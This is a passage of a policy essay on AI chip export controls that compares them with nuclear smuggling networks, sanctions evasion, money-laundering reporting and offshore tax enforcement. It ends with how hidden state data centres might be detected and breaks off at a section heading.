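Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built the best-known private supply chain for nuclear equipment. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch engineering firm that served a European maker of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with copies of the designs and a good knowledge of which companies made the parts.

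At first, Khan's network only bought equipment. Its Pakistani agents ordered from European firms, often one component at a time, because export lists covered complete machines better than their parts. From the late 1980s, Khan also sold his knowledge and equipment. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how the technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

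Libya's order was the most ambitious, since the country had few engineers who could copy a design and wanted something close to a complete plant. A factory in Malaysia made parts, a trading company in Dubai handled orders and hid their destination, and European businessmen who had known Khan for years found suppliers and supervised the work. Many of the workers and subcontractors probably did not know what they were making.

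A supplier like this spares each customer much of the work of evasion. Libya could buy some of the skill it lacked instead of developing its own contacts in Germany and front companies in Dubai. But sharing a supplier is also risky, because evidence from one customer can expose another. When Libya handed over its records, investigators learned a great deal about what Khan might have sold to Iran.

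Intelligence services knew about Khan for most of his career. The Dutch authorities suspected him by 1975. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest him because it wanted to watch what he did. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on a procedural point. By about 2000 British and American services had informants inside the network. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer at the Malaysian factory, has said he was one of them.

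In October 2003 the German-owned ship BBC China, carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, diverted to an Italian port at American and British request. This was about 28 years after the first suspicions and about 16 years after the first sale to Iran. An agency that watches a network can learn who its suppliers and customers are, but the customers receive their goods in the meantime.

Ignorance doesn't explain most of the delay. Sokolski writes in his introduction to *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a collection of studies on the subject, that the United States "sat on intelligence" about Khan. Washington needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan in the 1980s, and again after the attacks of September 2001. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a study of when governments publicise violations, offers another reason for silence. Even a government that strongly supports a rule may keep quiet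 about a breach, because publicity could convince other countries that cheating is common and that they should cheat too.

Public cases can therefore understate how much governments have detected. If American prosecutors have charged no Chinese ministry over smuggled chips, that is weak evidence that American intelligence has found no ministry involved.

The seizure of the ship helped push Libya, which was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, to give up its programme that December. Pakistan could no longer deny what Khan had done. He confessed on television in February 2004, President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him, and he spent five years under house arrest. Pakistan never let American or international investigators question him. Courts in Germany, Switzerland and South Africa convicted a few of his associates, who spent little time in prison after their trials.

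The network collapsed because it had lost its secrecy and its biggest customer, even though foreign courts could not reach its leader. Its helpers abroad were more exposed because they lived in countries whose governments could raid workshops. But other traders can learn from a network's failure. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* criticises supply controls for ignoring how such traders adapt, which leaves officials reacting to each new method after it appears.

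### A supplier whom everyone knew

Li Fangwei, a Chinese trader from Dalian also known as Karl Lee, had a simpler form of protection. American officials accuse him of selling Iran materials for ballistic missiles. The US Treasury sanctioned his company in 2006. New York prosecutors charged him in 2009, and federal prosecutors brought a new case in 2014, when the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest. He has never stood trial in the United States.

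According to the 2014 charges, Li used front companies to move more than 165 payments, worth about $8.5 million, through the American financial system after the first sanctions. He could easily adopt new company names. Investigators had identified Li, his methods and many of his firms, much as Western governments have identified most of Russia's shadow tankers by name, but he could still trade.

The authorities could still seize about $6.9 million linked to his front companies, because his customers paid partly in dollars and the banks that handled the payments had accounts in New York. A protected evader may therefore lose whatever passes through a country that enforces the rules. For a chip buyer in Shenzhen, that would include deposits paid to foreign suppliers and any servers in transit.

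China doesn't extradite its own citizens, and it publicly opposed the American sanctions. This effectively protected him from foreign arrest. His years of continued trading suggest that Beijing also tolerated his sales, but not that it directed them. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, had already concluded that traditional controls barely affected Russian, Chinese and North Korean suppliers, though they might slow the trade or make it more expensive.

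### North Korea

North Korea shows that tighter controls do not always make the remaining evaders easy to deal with. It is poor, it has few friends, and every customs service knows to look out for it, yet it tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017. The researcher Salisbury writes that its missile programme has taken "huge steps forward" under one of the most extensive sanctions regimes in history.

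A conspicuous country can still hide some of its activities. Satellites had watched the nuclear complex at Yongbyon for decades before North Korean officials showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant there in November 2010. The North Koreans had fitted the plant into an existing building, so it looked like nothing new from above. American intelligence had suspected an enrichment programme for years, but Sokolski writes that the United States acted on this information very late.

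Outside monitoring has since become harder. A panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on North Korean evasion until April 2024, when the panel's mandate ended after a Russian veto. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then replaced it with the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It can publish findings without Russia's consent, but it has no UN mandate, and Russia and China can dismiss it as partisan.

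In its first report, in May 2025, the team found that North Korea had sent Russia as many as 9 million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024, and at least 100 ballistic missiles. Russia had voted for many of the sanctions on North Korea but was now one of the main parties helping it break them. It supplied North Korea with more than a million barrels of refined oil in a year, more than twice the UN limit of 500,000 from all countries combined.

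The team's second report, in October 2025, attributed to North Korea the theft of at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025. It also described North Korean programmers who took remote jobs under false identities, many of them working from China and Russia. Sanctions on coal, textiles and other exports had closed much of the country's lawful trade, and they seem to have pushed it into methods that take more skill. But theft on this scale would probably have tempted a government short of money even without the newer sanctions.

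At that rate North Korea steals about $1.6 billion a year, enough to buy about 59,000 H200s at the reported Chinese price. No public evidence suggests that it has bought chips on near this scale, and it would struggle to power them. The comparison shows only that high prices might not keep even a very poor state out of the market.

North Korea partly fits both arguments about tightening. As the exposure argument predicts, outsiders know it is evading controls and can describe many of its methods in detail. But North Korea has also become more capable, and because its neighbours protect it, outsiders can't act on most of what they know.

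### Home-built equipment and the case for delay

Trade controls might also push a state to make equipment itself, which leaves fewer invoices and shipments to find. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. A secret plant would be extremely difficult to detect.

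R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities, 13 did so without outside help, according to Jenkins's summary of the work. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp concludes that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He would put more effort into changing states' reasons for wanting the bomb.

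Others see much less self-reliance. Carnegie's *Parsing the Hype* (2010) describes an event where two speakers who had written books on nuclear trade discussed how states, firms and smuggling networks help countries that seek the bomb. In this account, such countries rarely manage alone. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Kemp counts countries that mastered centrifuges, and many of them, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. The countries most able to do without imports often had the least interest in a bomb, while Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all used foreign designs or parts.

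Jenkins reports that Kemp accepts that controls make a state develop the technology itself, spend time dealing with faults, and settle for poorer machines. In an interview, Kemp adds that running a research programme is still hard, and that weak institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Technical barriers make such weaknesses worse, so controls may stop a badly run programme but only delay a well-run one.

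Whether the delay helps depends on how much harder the programme becomes to find. Suppose a state that imports its equipment needs five years and runs a 10% risk of exposure each year. Other countries then have a 41% chance of finding the programme before it finishes. If controls force the state to build everything itself, and this takes ten years at the same yearly risk, the chance rises to 65%. But if building the equipment domestically also halves the yearly risk to 5%, the chance is 40%, about the same as with imports.

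These figures are invented, but they illustrate where Kemp and his critics differ. Kemp thinks making equipment domestically removes most of the traces, while Narang emphasises the extra time it takes. Even in the last case, other governments gain five years to negotiate, and the state might change its leader or its policy. For compute, Chinese-made AI chips correspond to the home-built centrifuge, but a leading-edge chip is much harder to copy than a 1960s centrifuge.

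## Money laundering and offshore tax evasion under tighter rules

Banks have watched for suspicious customers for much longer than chip sellers have. The United States has required banks to report large cash transactions since 1970, and over the past twenty years governments have closed several routes for hiding money abroad. Economists have measured offshore tax evasion before and after some of these changes, and their measurements are the best evidence of what evaders do when controls tighten repeatedly.

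### Reporting thresholds and split deposits

American banks must report any cash transaction over $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Many money launderers, who want illegal earnings to look lawful, try to avoid these reports by breaking large sums into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring or smurfing.

Depositing $1 million in cash $9,900 at a time takes 102 deposits. Spreading them across branches on one day doesn't help, because a bank has to add up a customer's cash transactions for the day, as Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* explains. The launderer therefore has to make one deposit each working day for about five months, or use several helpers with their own accounts.

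These deposits also form an odd pattern. A restaurant might bank $6,200 after a quiet day and $13,400 after a busy one, but it would hardly ever bank just under $10,000 a hundred times in a row. A launderer can vary the amounts, but if they average $5,000, depositing the same total takes 200 deposits. Customers who split rented compute to stay below a threshold face the same trade-off.

In 1996 the United States introduced a second report, the suspicious activity report, which a bank files when a customer's behaviour looks wrong. Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that regulators left "suspicious" vague on purpose. A launderer can plan around a $10,000 limit but can't be sure what will worry a bank clerk.

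The number of reports is a poor guide to the amount of money involved. In an analysis of reports on suspected human smuggling, summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026), banks and similar institutions filed about 3% of the reports, but these covered 61% of the money, or roughly $3 billion. Their average report therefore involved about 50 times as much money as the average report from other businesses, such as money transfer firms.

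### How bigger fines can make reports less useful

Takáts argues that raising fines on banks for missing money laundering works only up to a point, after which banks protect themselves by reporting almost everything. He calls this "crying wolf", after the fable of the boy whose false alarms taught people to ignore him.

His model has one bank, one government and one transfer, which may be laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transfer is criminal, and then it decides whether to file a report. The government sees the report but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

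Suppose 10% of transfers are laundering and the bank's signal about each transfer is right 90% of the time. The bank gets a warning about 18% of transfers, and half of those are laundering. Only about 1.2% of the other 82% are laundering. If the bank reports only the transfers with warnings, the government can concentrate on them. If investigation costs make it worth establishing the truth about half of the reported transfers, the government catches 45% of the laundering.

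If the bank reports every transfer, the government again has to guess which ones involve laundering. At the same costs, it is now worth establishing the truth about only one transfer in ten, so the government catches 10% of the laundering. Part of the drop occurs because the government spends less when its investigations find laundering less often. With its original budget it would catch 21%, still less than half the earlier figure.

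The bank's choice depends on the expected fine. Let *β* be the chance that a transfer without a warning is laundering, *I* the chance that the government proves it, *F* the fine, and *c* the cost of filing a report. The bank reports even transfers without a warning once *βIF* is greater than *c*. In the example *β* and *I* are both about 1.2%, so if a report costs $100, the bank starts reporting everything when the fine passes roughly $670,000. But if monitoring costs $20 per transfer, the bank won't monitor at all unless the fine is at least $35,000.

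In the same model, if half of the launderers give up, so that only 5% of transfers are criminal, the smallest fine that works rises to about $130,000, because a bank that skips its checks has fewer crimes to miss and so less to fear. This is a problem for the exposure argument, since removing most evaders can give banks, or chip sellers, less reason to look for the rest unless the government raises the fine.

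Takáts recommends smaller fines and perhaps a fee for each report, which would make a bank think before filing one. His advice assumes the bank is honest, but a government that suspects a bank of helping launderers has good reason to punish it heavily.

### Whether more reports have meant less information

Takáts cites some American evidence for his model. In the decade before 2006, fines rose and banks filed more reports, but money-laundering prosecutions fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered were stable. The government's priorities also changed, particularly after the attacks of September 2001, so the fall in prosecutions may have had other causes.

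Reporting has kept growing since then. Businesses filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The 2025 figure is about 13,000 a day, far more than investigators could read closely.

Investigators seem to use the reports mostly to look up people they already suspect. In 2025, 88.6% of the cases that the US tax agency's criminal investigators opened concerned someone with at least one report on file, but only 11.7% of its investigations began with a report. An investigator who already has a name can search millions of reports in seconds, and useless ones do little harm. Useless reports are a much bigger problem when investigators are looking for new suspects, which is the only use in Takáts's model.

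These counts don't show how the share of useful reports has changed, so we can't tell from them whether the reports have become less informative. About 20,000 suspicious activity reports in 2025 concerned the subjects of five FBI programmes. That is roughly 0.4% of the year's filings, but hundreds of other agencies also search the data. In FinCEN's survey, 90% of the users who responded thought the data helped them identify new leads. However, the response rate was low, and people who answer such surveys probably use the data more than those who don't.

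The American cannabis trade is the clearest example of dilution. Cannabis has long been legal in many states but not under federal law, so banks file reports on cannabis businesses even when nothing seems wrong. About 80% of those reports flag no suspicious activity, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025).

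Italian evidence is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports afterwards, especially when the authorities then took some action, and the increase wasn't limited to poor reports. The kind of pressure may matter as much as the amount, because an inspector can examine how a bank decides what to report, whereas the fines in Takáts's model punish a bank only for missing a crime.

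Bank reports can also reveal networks that serve a state. FinCEN used them to trace about $9 billion in 2024 transfers that may have been linked to Iranian shadow banking, according to Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity*. But businesses filed some of those reports as late as July 2025, at least six months after the transfers.

### Asking for a company without showing identification

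A launderer can avoid much of this scrutiny by holding an account through a shell company, which exists on paper and does no real business. International rules from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), through which governments set standards against money laundering, require the firms that set up such companies to establish who really owns them.

The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested the rules by posing as customers. In *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, they report that they sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries under 21 invented names. Each email asked for help setting up a company confidentially. The researchers varied the rest of the text at random, so any consistent difference in the replies had to come from what the emails said.

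The ordinary customer came from a rich country with little corruption. One risky customer came from a very corrupt country and worked in government procurement. Another was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. Others offered to pay extra or mentioned the legal rules. The table shows how firms outside the United States responded to four of these customers.

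| Response | Ordinary customer | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk | Offer to pay extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a company, no identification | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| Asked for some identification | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% | 17.6% |
| Asked for proper identification | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% | 12.3% |
| Did not reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 49.9% |

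Warning signs mostly made firms less likely to answer. Among firms willing to do business, 20% asked for no identification from the ordinary customer, 23% from the customer who looked like a corruption risk, and 17% from the one who looked like a terrorism risk. Firms that agreed to deal with the riskier customers therefore checked them hardly any more closely.

A determined customer can write to more firms. On these figures, an ordinary customer needs about 12 emails on average to find a firm that asks for no identification, and an apparent terrorist needs 18 or 19, which is perhaps another hour's work. A refusal would stop a launderer careless enough to give up after just one, but probably few people are that careless.

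*Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015) reports that mentioning international law in emails requesting anonymous companies had no significant effect on firms' willingness to offer them. American firms became less willing when the email mentioned the US tax agency, which could investigate them. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, perhaps because of years of foreign pressure on the havens. A customer had to approach more than 25 firms in offshore centres to get an anonymous company, but only about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD.

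The researchers repeated the experiment about ten years later, after the FATF had revised its standards and many countries had tightened their own. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) found that the share of emails that produced an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%. Requests for proper identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two samples contained different firms, so the small rise in anonymous offers may not reflect a real change. But there was no sign that the stricter rules had made anonymous companies harder to buy.

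Banks did not seem much more careful. For *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) set up real shell companies in countries with different risks and made 15,563 requests for bank accounts. About 23% received a reply. Most warning signs had little effect on how banks responded, although the 116 scholars they surveyed had expected banks to respond strongly to risk. Banks also did not respond differently to a company with a turnover of $500,000 and one with $30 million. The published version, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), suggests that banks were following routines instead of assessing each customer.

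An email exchange covers only the first step of opening an account, and a bank might check more carefully before accepting any money. The results are still a warning for chip sellers, who also follow a routine when they screen customers. However, a front company that orders thousands of chips needs a believable data centre as well.

### Where refused customers go

Banks more often refused the two most alarming kinds of customer, those who demanded secrecy and those with a company or trust from Pakistan, but didn't check them more closely. Bankers call it de-risking when they refuse or drop a whole class of customers, which costs less than investigating each one. About 13% of the cannabis reports record that a bank or other institution had ended its relationship with a customer.

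De-risking, in which banks turn away customers they consider risky, protects the bank but may make enforcement harder. Customers whom every bank has rejected have to move money some other way, so they no longer leave bank records. Some of them are honest, such as a charity working in Pakistan, so an investigator can't assume that anyone without a bank has something to hide. Chinese retailers who lose access to lawful cloud services would be in much the same position as the charity.

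One alternative is hawala, an informal way of sending money that is common in South Asia and the Middle East. A worker in Dubai gives cash to a broker, who messages a partner in Karachi, and the partner pays the worker's family in rupees. The brokers settle their accounts later, perhaps when someone in Karachi wants to send money the other way. Banks see at most an occasional settlement between two traders. Most customers are probably migrants who want a cheap service, which gives launderers many lawful payments to hide among.

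### Whether professional launderers are easier to find

Tighter rules also create work for specialists. Takáts cites estimates that launderers charge 5% to 15% of the money they handle. A drug dealer who once carried his own cash to the bank may find this fee worth paying when banks ask more questions. Stephen Saccoccia, an American launderer, moved up to $550 million for the Cali and Medellín cartels until his prosecution in 1993.

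More recently, Mexican drug cartels have turned to Chinese laundering networks. FinCEN issued an advisory about these networks in August 2025. A network can buy a cartel's cash in the United States and sell the dollars to Chinese customers who want more foreign currency than their government allows. Those customers pay in yuan inside China, and the network pays the cartel in Mexico. Little or no money has to cross a border through a bank.

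When many criminals share one launderer, any one of them can lead investigators to that person. Suppose 100 criminals each have a 2% chance a year of exposing whoever handles their money. If they all launder their own, investigators find about two of them a year. If five professionals serve 20 clients each, each professional has a 33% chance of being exposed in a year, and on average investigators find the launderers of about 33 clients a year. A professional would have to be about 20 times as careful as the amateurs to cancel this effect.

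That may be possible for someone who never meets the clients and lives in a country that won't extradite him. Finding a professional also helps less if the records don't name the clients, or if the clients can hire a replacement the following week. The cartels kept making money after Saccoccia went to prison.

There is no good count of professional launderers, so the share that authorities find is unknown. The known ones are those who left enough evidence. Concentration does, however, give a government a clearer target. In October 2025 FinCEN cut the Cambodian firm Huione Group off from the American financial system with a single rule, which it couldn't have done to thousands of unconnected individuals. A smuggling broker who supplies many Chinese chip buyers is exposed in the same way, unlike buyers with their own supply lines.

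### How tax evaders responded to treaties

For most of the past century, a rich French person could put money in a Swiss bank, leave the income off the tax return and expect nobody to notice. In 2005 the European Union introduced a tax on interest its residents earned in several havens. The tax exempted accounts held through shell companies, and the use of such companies increased (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023, *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*).

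A much larger attempt followed in April 2009, when the G20, a group of the biggest economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, but almost a third of these were with other havens and did not help the countries that were losing tax revenue.

The treaties were also weak. A government could ask only about a named taxpayer whom it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests under its treaties between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if every request had concerned one of those clients, a client's chance of being the subject of a request would have been less than 1% a year.

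Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, used confidential quarterly figures on deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositors' country, from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. They could check, for example, whether French deposits in Switzerland fell after the two countries signed a treaty, and whether French deposits rose elsewhere.

A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%. Most of that money went to havens that had no treaty with the owner's country, and two years after the crackdown began, total deposits in havens had not changed. In one French case, a wealth manager was secretly recorded advising a very rich client to move undeclared money from Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay. The client brought the money home only after newspapers published the story.

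The figures combine the deposits of tax evaders with those of companies, so Johannesen and Zucman couldn't measure evaders' behaviour directly. Some owners may also have kept their money in Switzerland and put the account in a shell company's name. Swiss data on income that European account holders declared voluntarily showed no sign that the treaties had made them more honest.

Evaders could easily move their money to another haven because the network of information-sharing treaties had many gaps. A full network between 52 havens and about 220 countries and territories would have needed around 11,000 treaties. By mid-2011, havens had made roughly 1,000 agreements or legal changes that allowed them to share information. A haven that signed only the required 12 treaties could gain customers from more cooperative havens.

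### What automatic reporting changed

After the third round of pressure, tax authorities no longer had to suspect someone before they could get information about that person's foreign accounts. A 2010 US law requires banks around the world to report accounts belonging to Americans, and the United States enforced it from 2014 by threatening penalties. More than 100 countries and territories then adopted a similar system, the Common Reporting Standard, starting in 2017. Under that standard, a Swiss bank reports a French customer's account to the Swiss authorities, who send the information to France every year.

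Economists estimate hidden offshore wealth by adding up gaps between countries' financial records. If a French resident holds American shares through a Swiss bank, American statisticians record the shares as foreign-owned, but French statisticians usually don't see them and Swiss statisticians correctly don't count them as Swiss wealth. Comparing Chinese and Malaysian trade records similarly gives a rough measure of missing servers.

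Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that households held about $12 trillion offshore in 2022, equal to 12% of world GDP. The share was around 10% before automatic reporting, so the money did not leave the havens overall. However, around 90% of offshore wealth was undeclared before the 2010s, and in their central scenario only 27% escaped tax in 2022. Offshore evasion therefore fell by about two-thirds, from roughly 9% of world GDP to 3.2%. The 27% is partly an assumption, since nobody can observe the undeclared share in every country.

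Denmark provides more direct evidence. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024) estimate that automatic reporting closed about 70% of the country's offshore tax gap, the unpaid tax that residents owed on foreign wealth. Some Danes began declaring their offshore income, and auditors used the new information to catch others, but the largest effect came from people bringing their wealth home. The researchers warn in *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* (Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation) that developing countries may benefit less because their tax offices can't process as many reports.

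Evasion probably fell partly because the new system covers most of the world, which leaves little room for displacement. But under the new system countries also send information without waiting for a request, and either change alone might have reduced evasion. The comparison shows that a weak result from one round of tightening need not predict the result of the next.

### Who stopped, who moved and who remained

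The people who stopped can't all have been small savers. In leaked bank records and tax amnesties from Scandinavia, the richest 0.01% of households owned about half of the offshore wealth. If they also owed half of Denmark's missing tax, a 70% reduction would require them to cut their own evasion by at least 40%, even if everyone else stopped completely. These households could afford excellent advisers, so the calculation seriously challenges the claim that tighter rules stop only careless evaders, although it combines data from different years and countries.

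Others moved their money into assets that the system doesn't cover. Some investors bought foreign property before automatic reporting began, because banks report financial accounts but not real estate. Switzerland's share of offshore wealth has also fallen, from almost half before the 2008 financial crisis to about a fifth today, while the shares of Singapore and Hong Kong have grown. Part of that change simply reflects Asia's growing wealth.

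Parrinello's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* describes how the remaining evaders can avoid the reports. They can hide behind several layers of companies, hold property or cryptocurrency, or use a firm that fails to report. Some countries haven't joined the system, and others sell citizenship, which can help a customer hide where they owe tax. Sometimes the customer effectively controls the firm that is supposed to report on them.

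Tax havens report about 40% less wealth than researchers think they hold. This gap shows how much wealth goes unreported under the new system, but not how much tax is evaded, because an owner may declare an account that the bank didn't report. The unreported wealth makes the estimate of the remaining evasion less certain than the estimate of the fall in evasion.

Ordinary audits may miss the evaders who remain. Alstadsæter and colleagues cite a 2021 study of American tax records by Guyton, Langetieg and three co-authors, which found that random audits miss most evasion through offshore accounts and through private businesses whose profits are taxed on the owners' returns. After correcting for this, the study estimated that the top 1% of earners fail to report more than 20% of their income, including about 6 percentage points that random audits don't detect.

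The paper explains this with a model in which evaders can pay a fixed cost to hide better. Suppose, as an invented example, that good concealment costs $50,000 a year and cuts the risk of getting caught from 5% to 1%, and that anyone caught loses twice the tax they evaded. Concealment is worth buying for someone who evades more than $625,000 in tax a year. If more audits raise the two risks to 20% and 4%, it becomes worthwhile above about $156,000. Tighter enforcement therefore leads some evaders to hide better and others to stop evading.

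Automatic reporting avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on an auditor noticing something. The evader also has to find a bank that will break the rules or an asset the rules don't cover. That is harder than leaving a line off a tax return, though clearly not impossible.

### How money differs from chips

A launderer can split money into almost any amounts and send it through thousands of accounts, and a dollar is worth the same in any of them. Chips, by contrast, are physical and scarce, and anyone who splits an order has to bring the chips back together to train a large model.

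Banks have many chances to catch a customer who launders money or evades tax, because the money keeps moving. They see each transfer through their accounts and keep records that investigators can search years later. Among companies that supply compute, only cloud providers have a comparable view of their customers.

Havens were also easier to replace than chip factories. When Switzerland signed a treaty, a depositor could choose among dozens of other havens eager for the business. A Chinese developer cut off from Nvidia doesn't have that many other chip makers to choose from, so switching suppliers should be less of a problem for chip controls than switching havens was for tax treaties in 2009. Smugglers can still change transit countries as easily as depositors changed havens.

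The most important difference is who receives the information. When a Swiss bank reports a Danish customer, the report goes to a Danish tax office that wants the money and can fine the customer. A chip's location report from Shenzhen would go only to American officials, who can't act in China. Automatic reports from cloud providers in Malaysia could be more useful if they went to the Malaysian government, which can act there.

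## Hidden state computing projects

The hardest case for the exposure argument arises when controls have almost completely worked. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, tracked nearly every chip and inspected each other's data centres, the small resellers and brokers would be gone. The only evader left might be a government secretly breaking the agreement it had signed. No such agreement exists, so the evidence consists mostly of calculations, many of them by people who favour one.

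### What a state has that a smuggler lacks

A government with chips already on its territory can hide some by leaving them off its declaration, without having to smuggle them across a border. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 2 million H100e. Beijing could hide 100,000 H100e by leaving out a twentieth of that total. Chinese companies bought many of these chips lawfully, so investigators would have no false invoices to trace them by.

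A government can also keep inspectors out of a military base, close the airspace above it and imprison employees who talk. It can build a power station for the site, so that no electricity company has a record of the power it uses. China would find this easier than most countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on a proposed agreement between China and the United States, points out that China already produces more power plants and electricity than the United States.

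A secret project might not need to train its models from scratch. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of Chinese military procurement documents, which show the army buying AI models that developers trained on American compute or distilled from American models. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which usually costs far less than training from scratch.

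A state project has weaknesses too. It needs a large staff, and foreign intelligence services watch a government much more closely than they watch a trader in Shenzhen.

### What Chinese factories could add

China is the only likely evader that could also make its own AI chips in quantity. An American official forecast that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Even if each chip matched an H100, their combined computing power would be less than half of what smugglers brought into China that year, by Epoch AI's central estimate. But the official was defending the controls, and the forecast is about 18 months old, so output has probably risen since.

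A lack of money is unlikely to limit production. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* endorses a prediction by Gerard DiPippo, of the American research institute RAND, that China's central and local governments will keep supporting high-tech industries even if economic growth stays weak.

Equipment and memory are harder to get. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. Chinese factories can partly make up for this by printing each layer in several steps on older machines, but this is slower and spoils more chips. The three firms that dominate high-bandwidth memory are South Korean or American, so a factory with plenty of processors may still be unable to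 finish them.

Chinese-made chips would suit a hidden project in China because no American company has a record of selling them. An agreement would therefore have to cover chips from Chinese factories as well as Nvidia's. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that halts production at any factory it can't track. They think a factory capable of making frontier chips would be too big and complex to hide today.

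### How detection depends on size

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so analysts look for unusual cooling equipment. They also look for a heavy power load that hardly varies between day and night. The table takes its information on cooling, and its rule of about 1 megawatt (MW) per 1,000 H100e, from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column is a separate calculation that assumes the chips run for ten months at 40% of their top speed. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP.

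| H100e at one site | Power | Cooling equipment | Training compute in ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 10²⁴ FLOP |

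A site with 10,000 H100e could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Cooling towers would look odd on a building that small, since only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100e needs only long metal cooling units on the roof or beside the building, much like those at a supermarket. With 100 H100e, the equipment fits in a 12-metre shipping container and uses a kind of cooling unit found at 43% of American commercial buildings.

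Electricity use becomes less distinctive in the same way. An electricity company can see a constant load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing as much as 500 MW. By one estimate, there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A team visiting 500 sites a year could cover the first group in under three years but would need 20 to 60 years for the second, not counting the ordinary buildings where someone could hide 100 chips.

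The claim that satellites can detect data centres as small as about 10,000 H100e rests on a single analysis. Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Those few cases can't establish the smallest size that satellites can detect, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

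The test also used data centres that nobody was trying to hide. A government that wanted to hide one could put it underground or generate its power on site. Sensors that detect vibration from cooling equipment might reveal an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

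Sites of that size could do substantial AI work. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 25,000 chips. If those were A100s, as most accounts say, they were equivalent to about 8,000 H100e. But CSIS also cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030, so a site at the limit of satellite detection would by then be far behind the leaders.

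### How many chips could be missing

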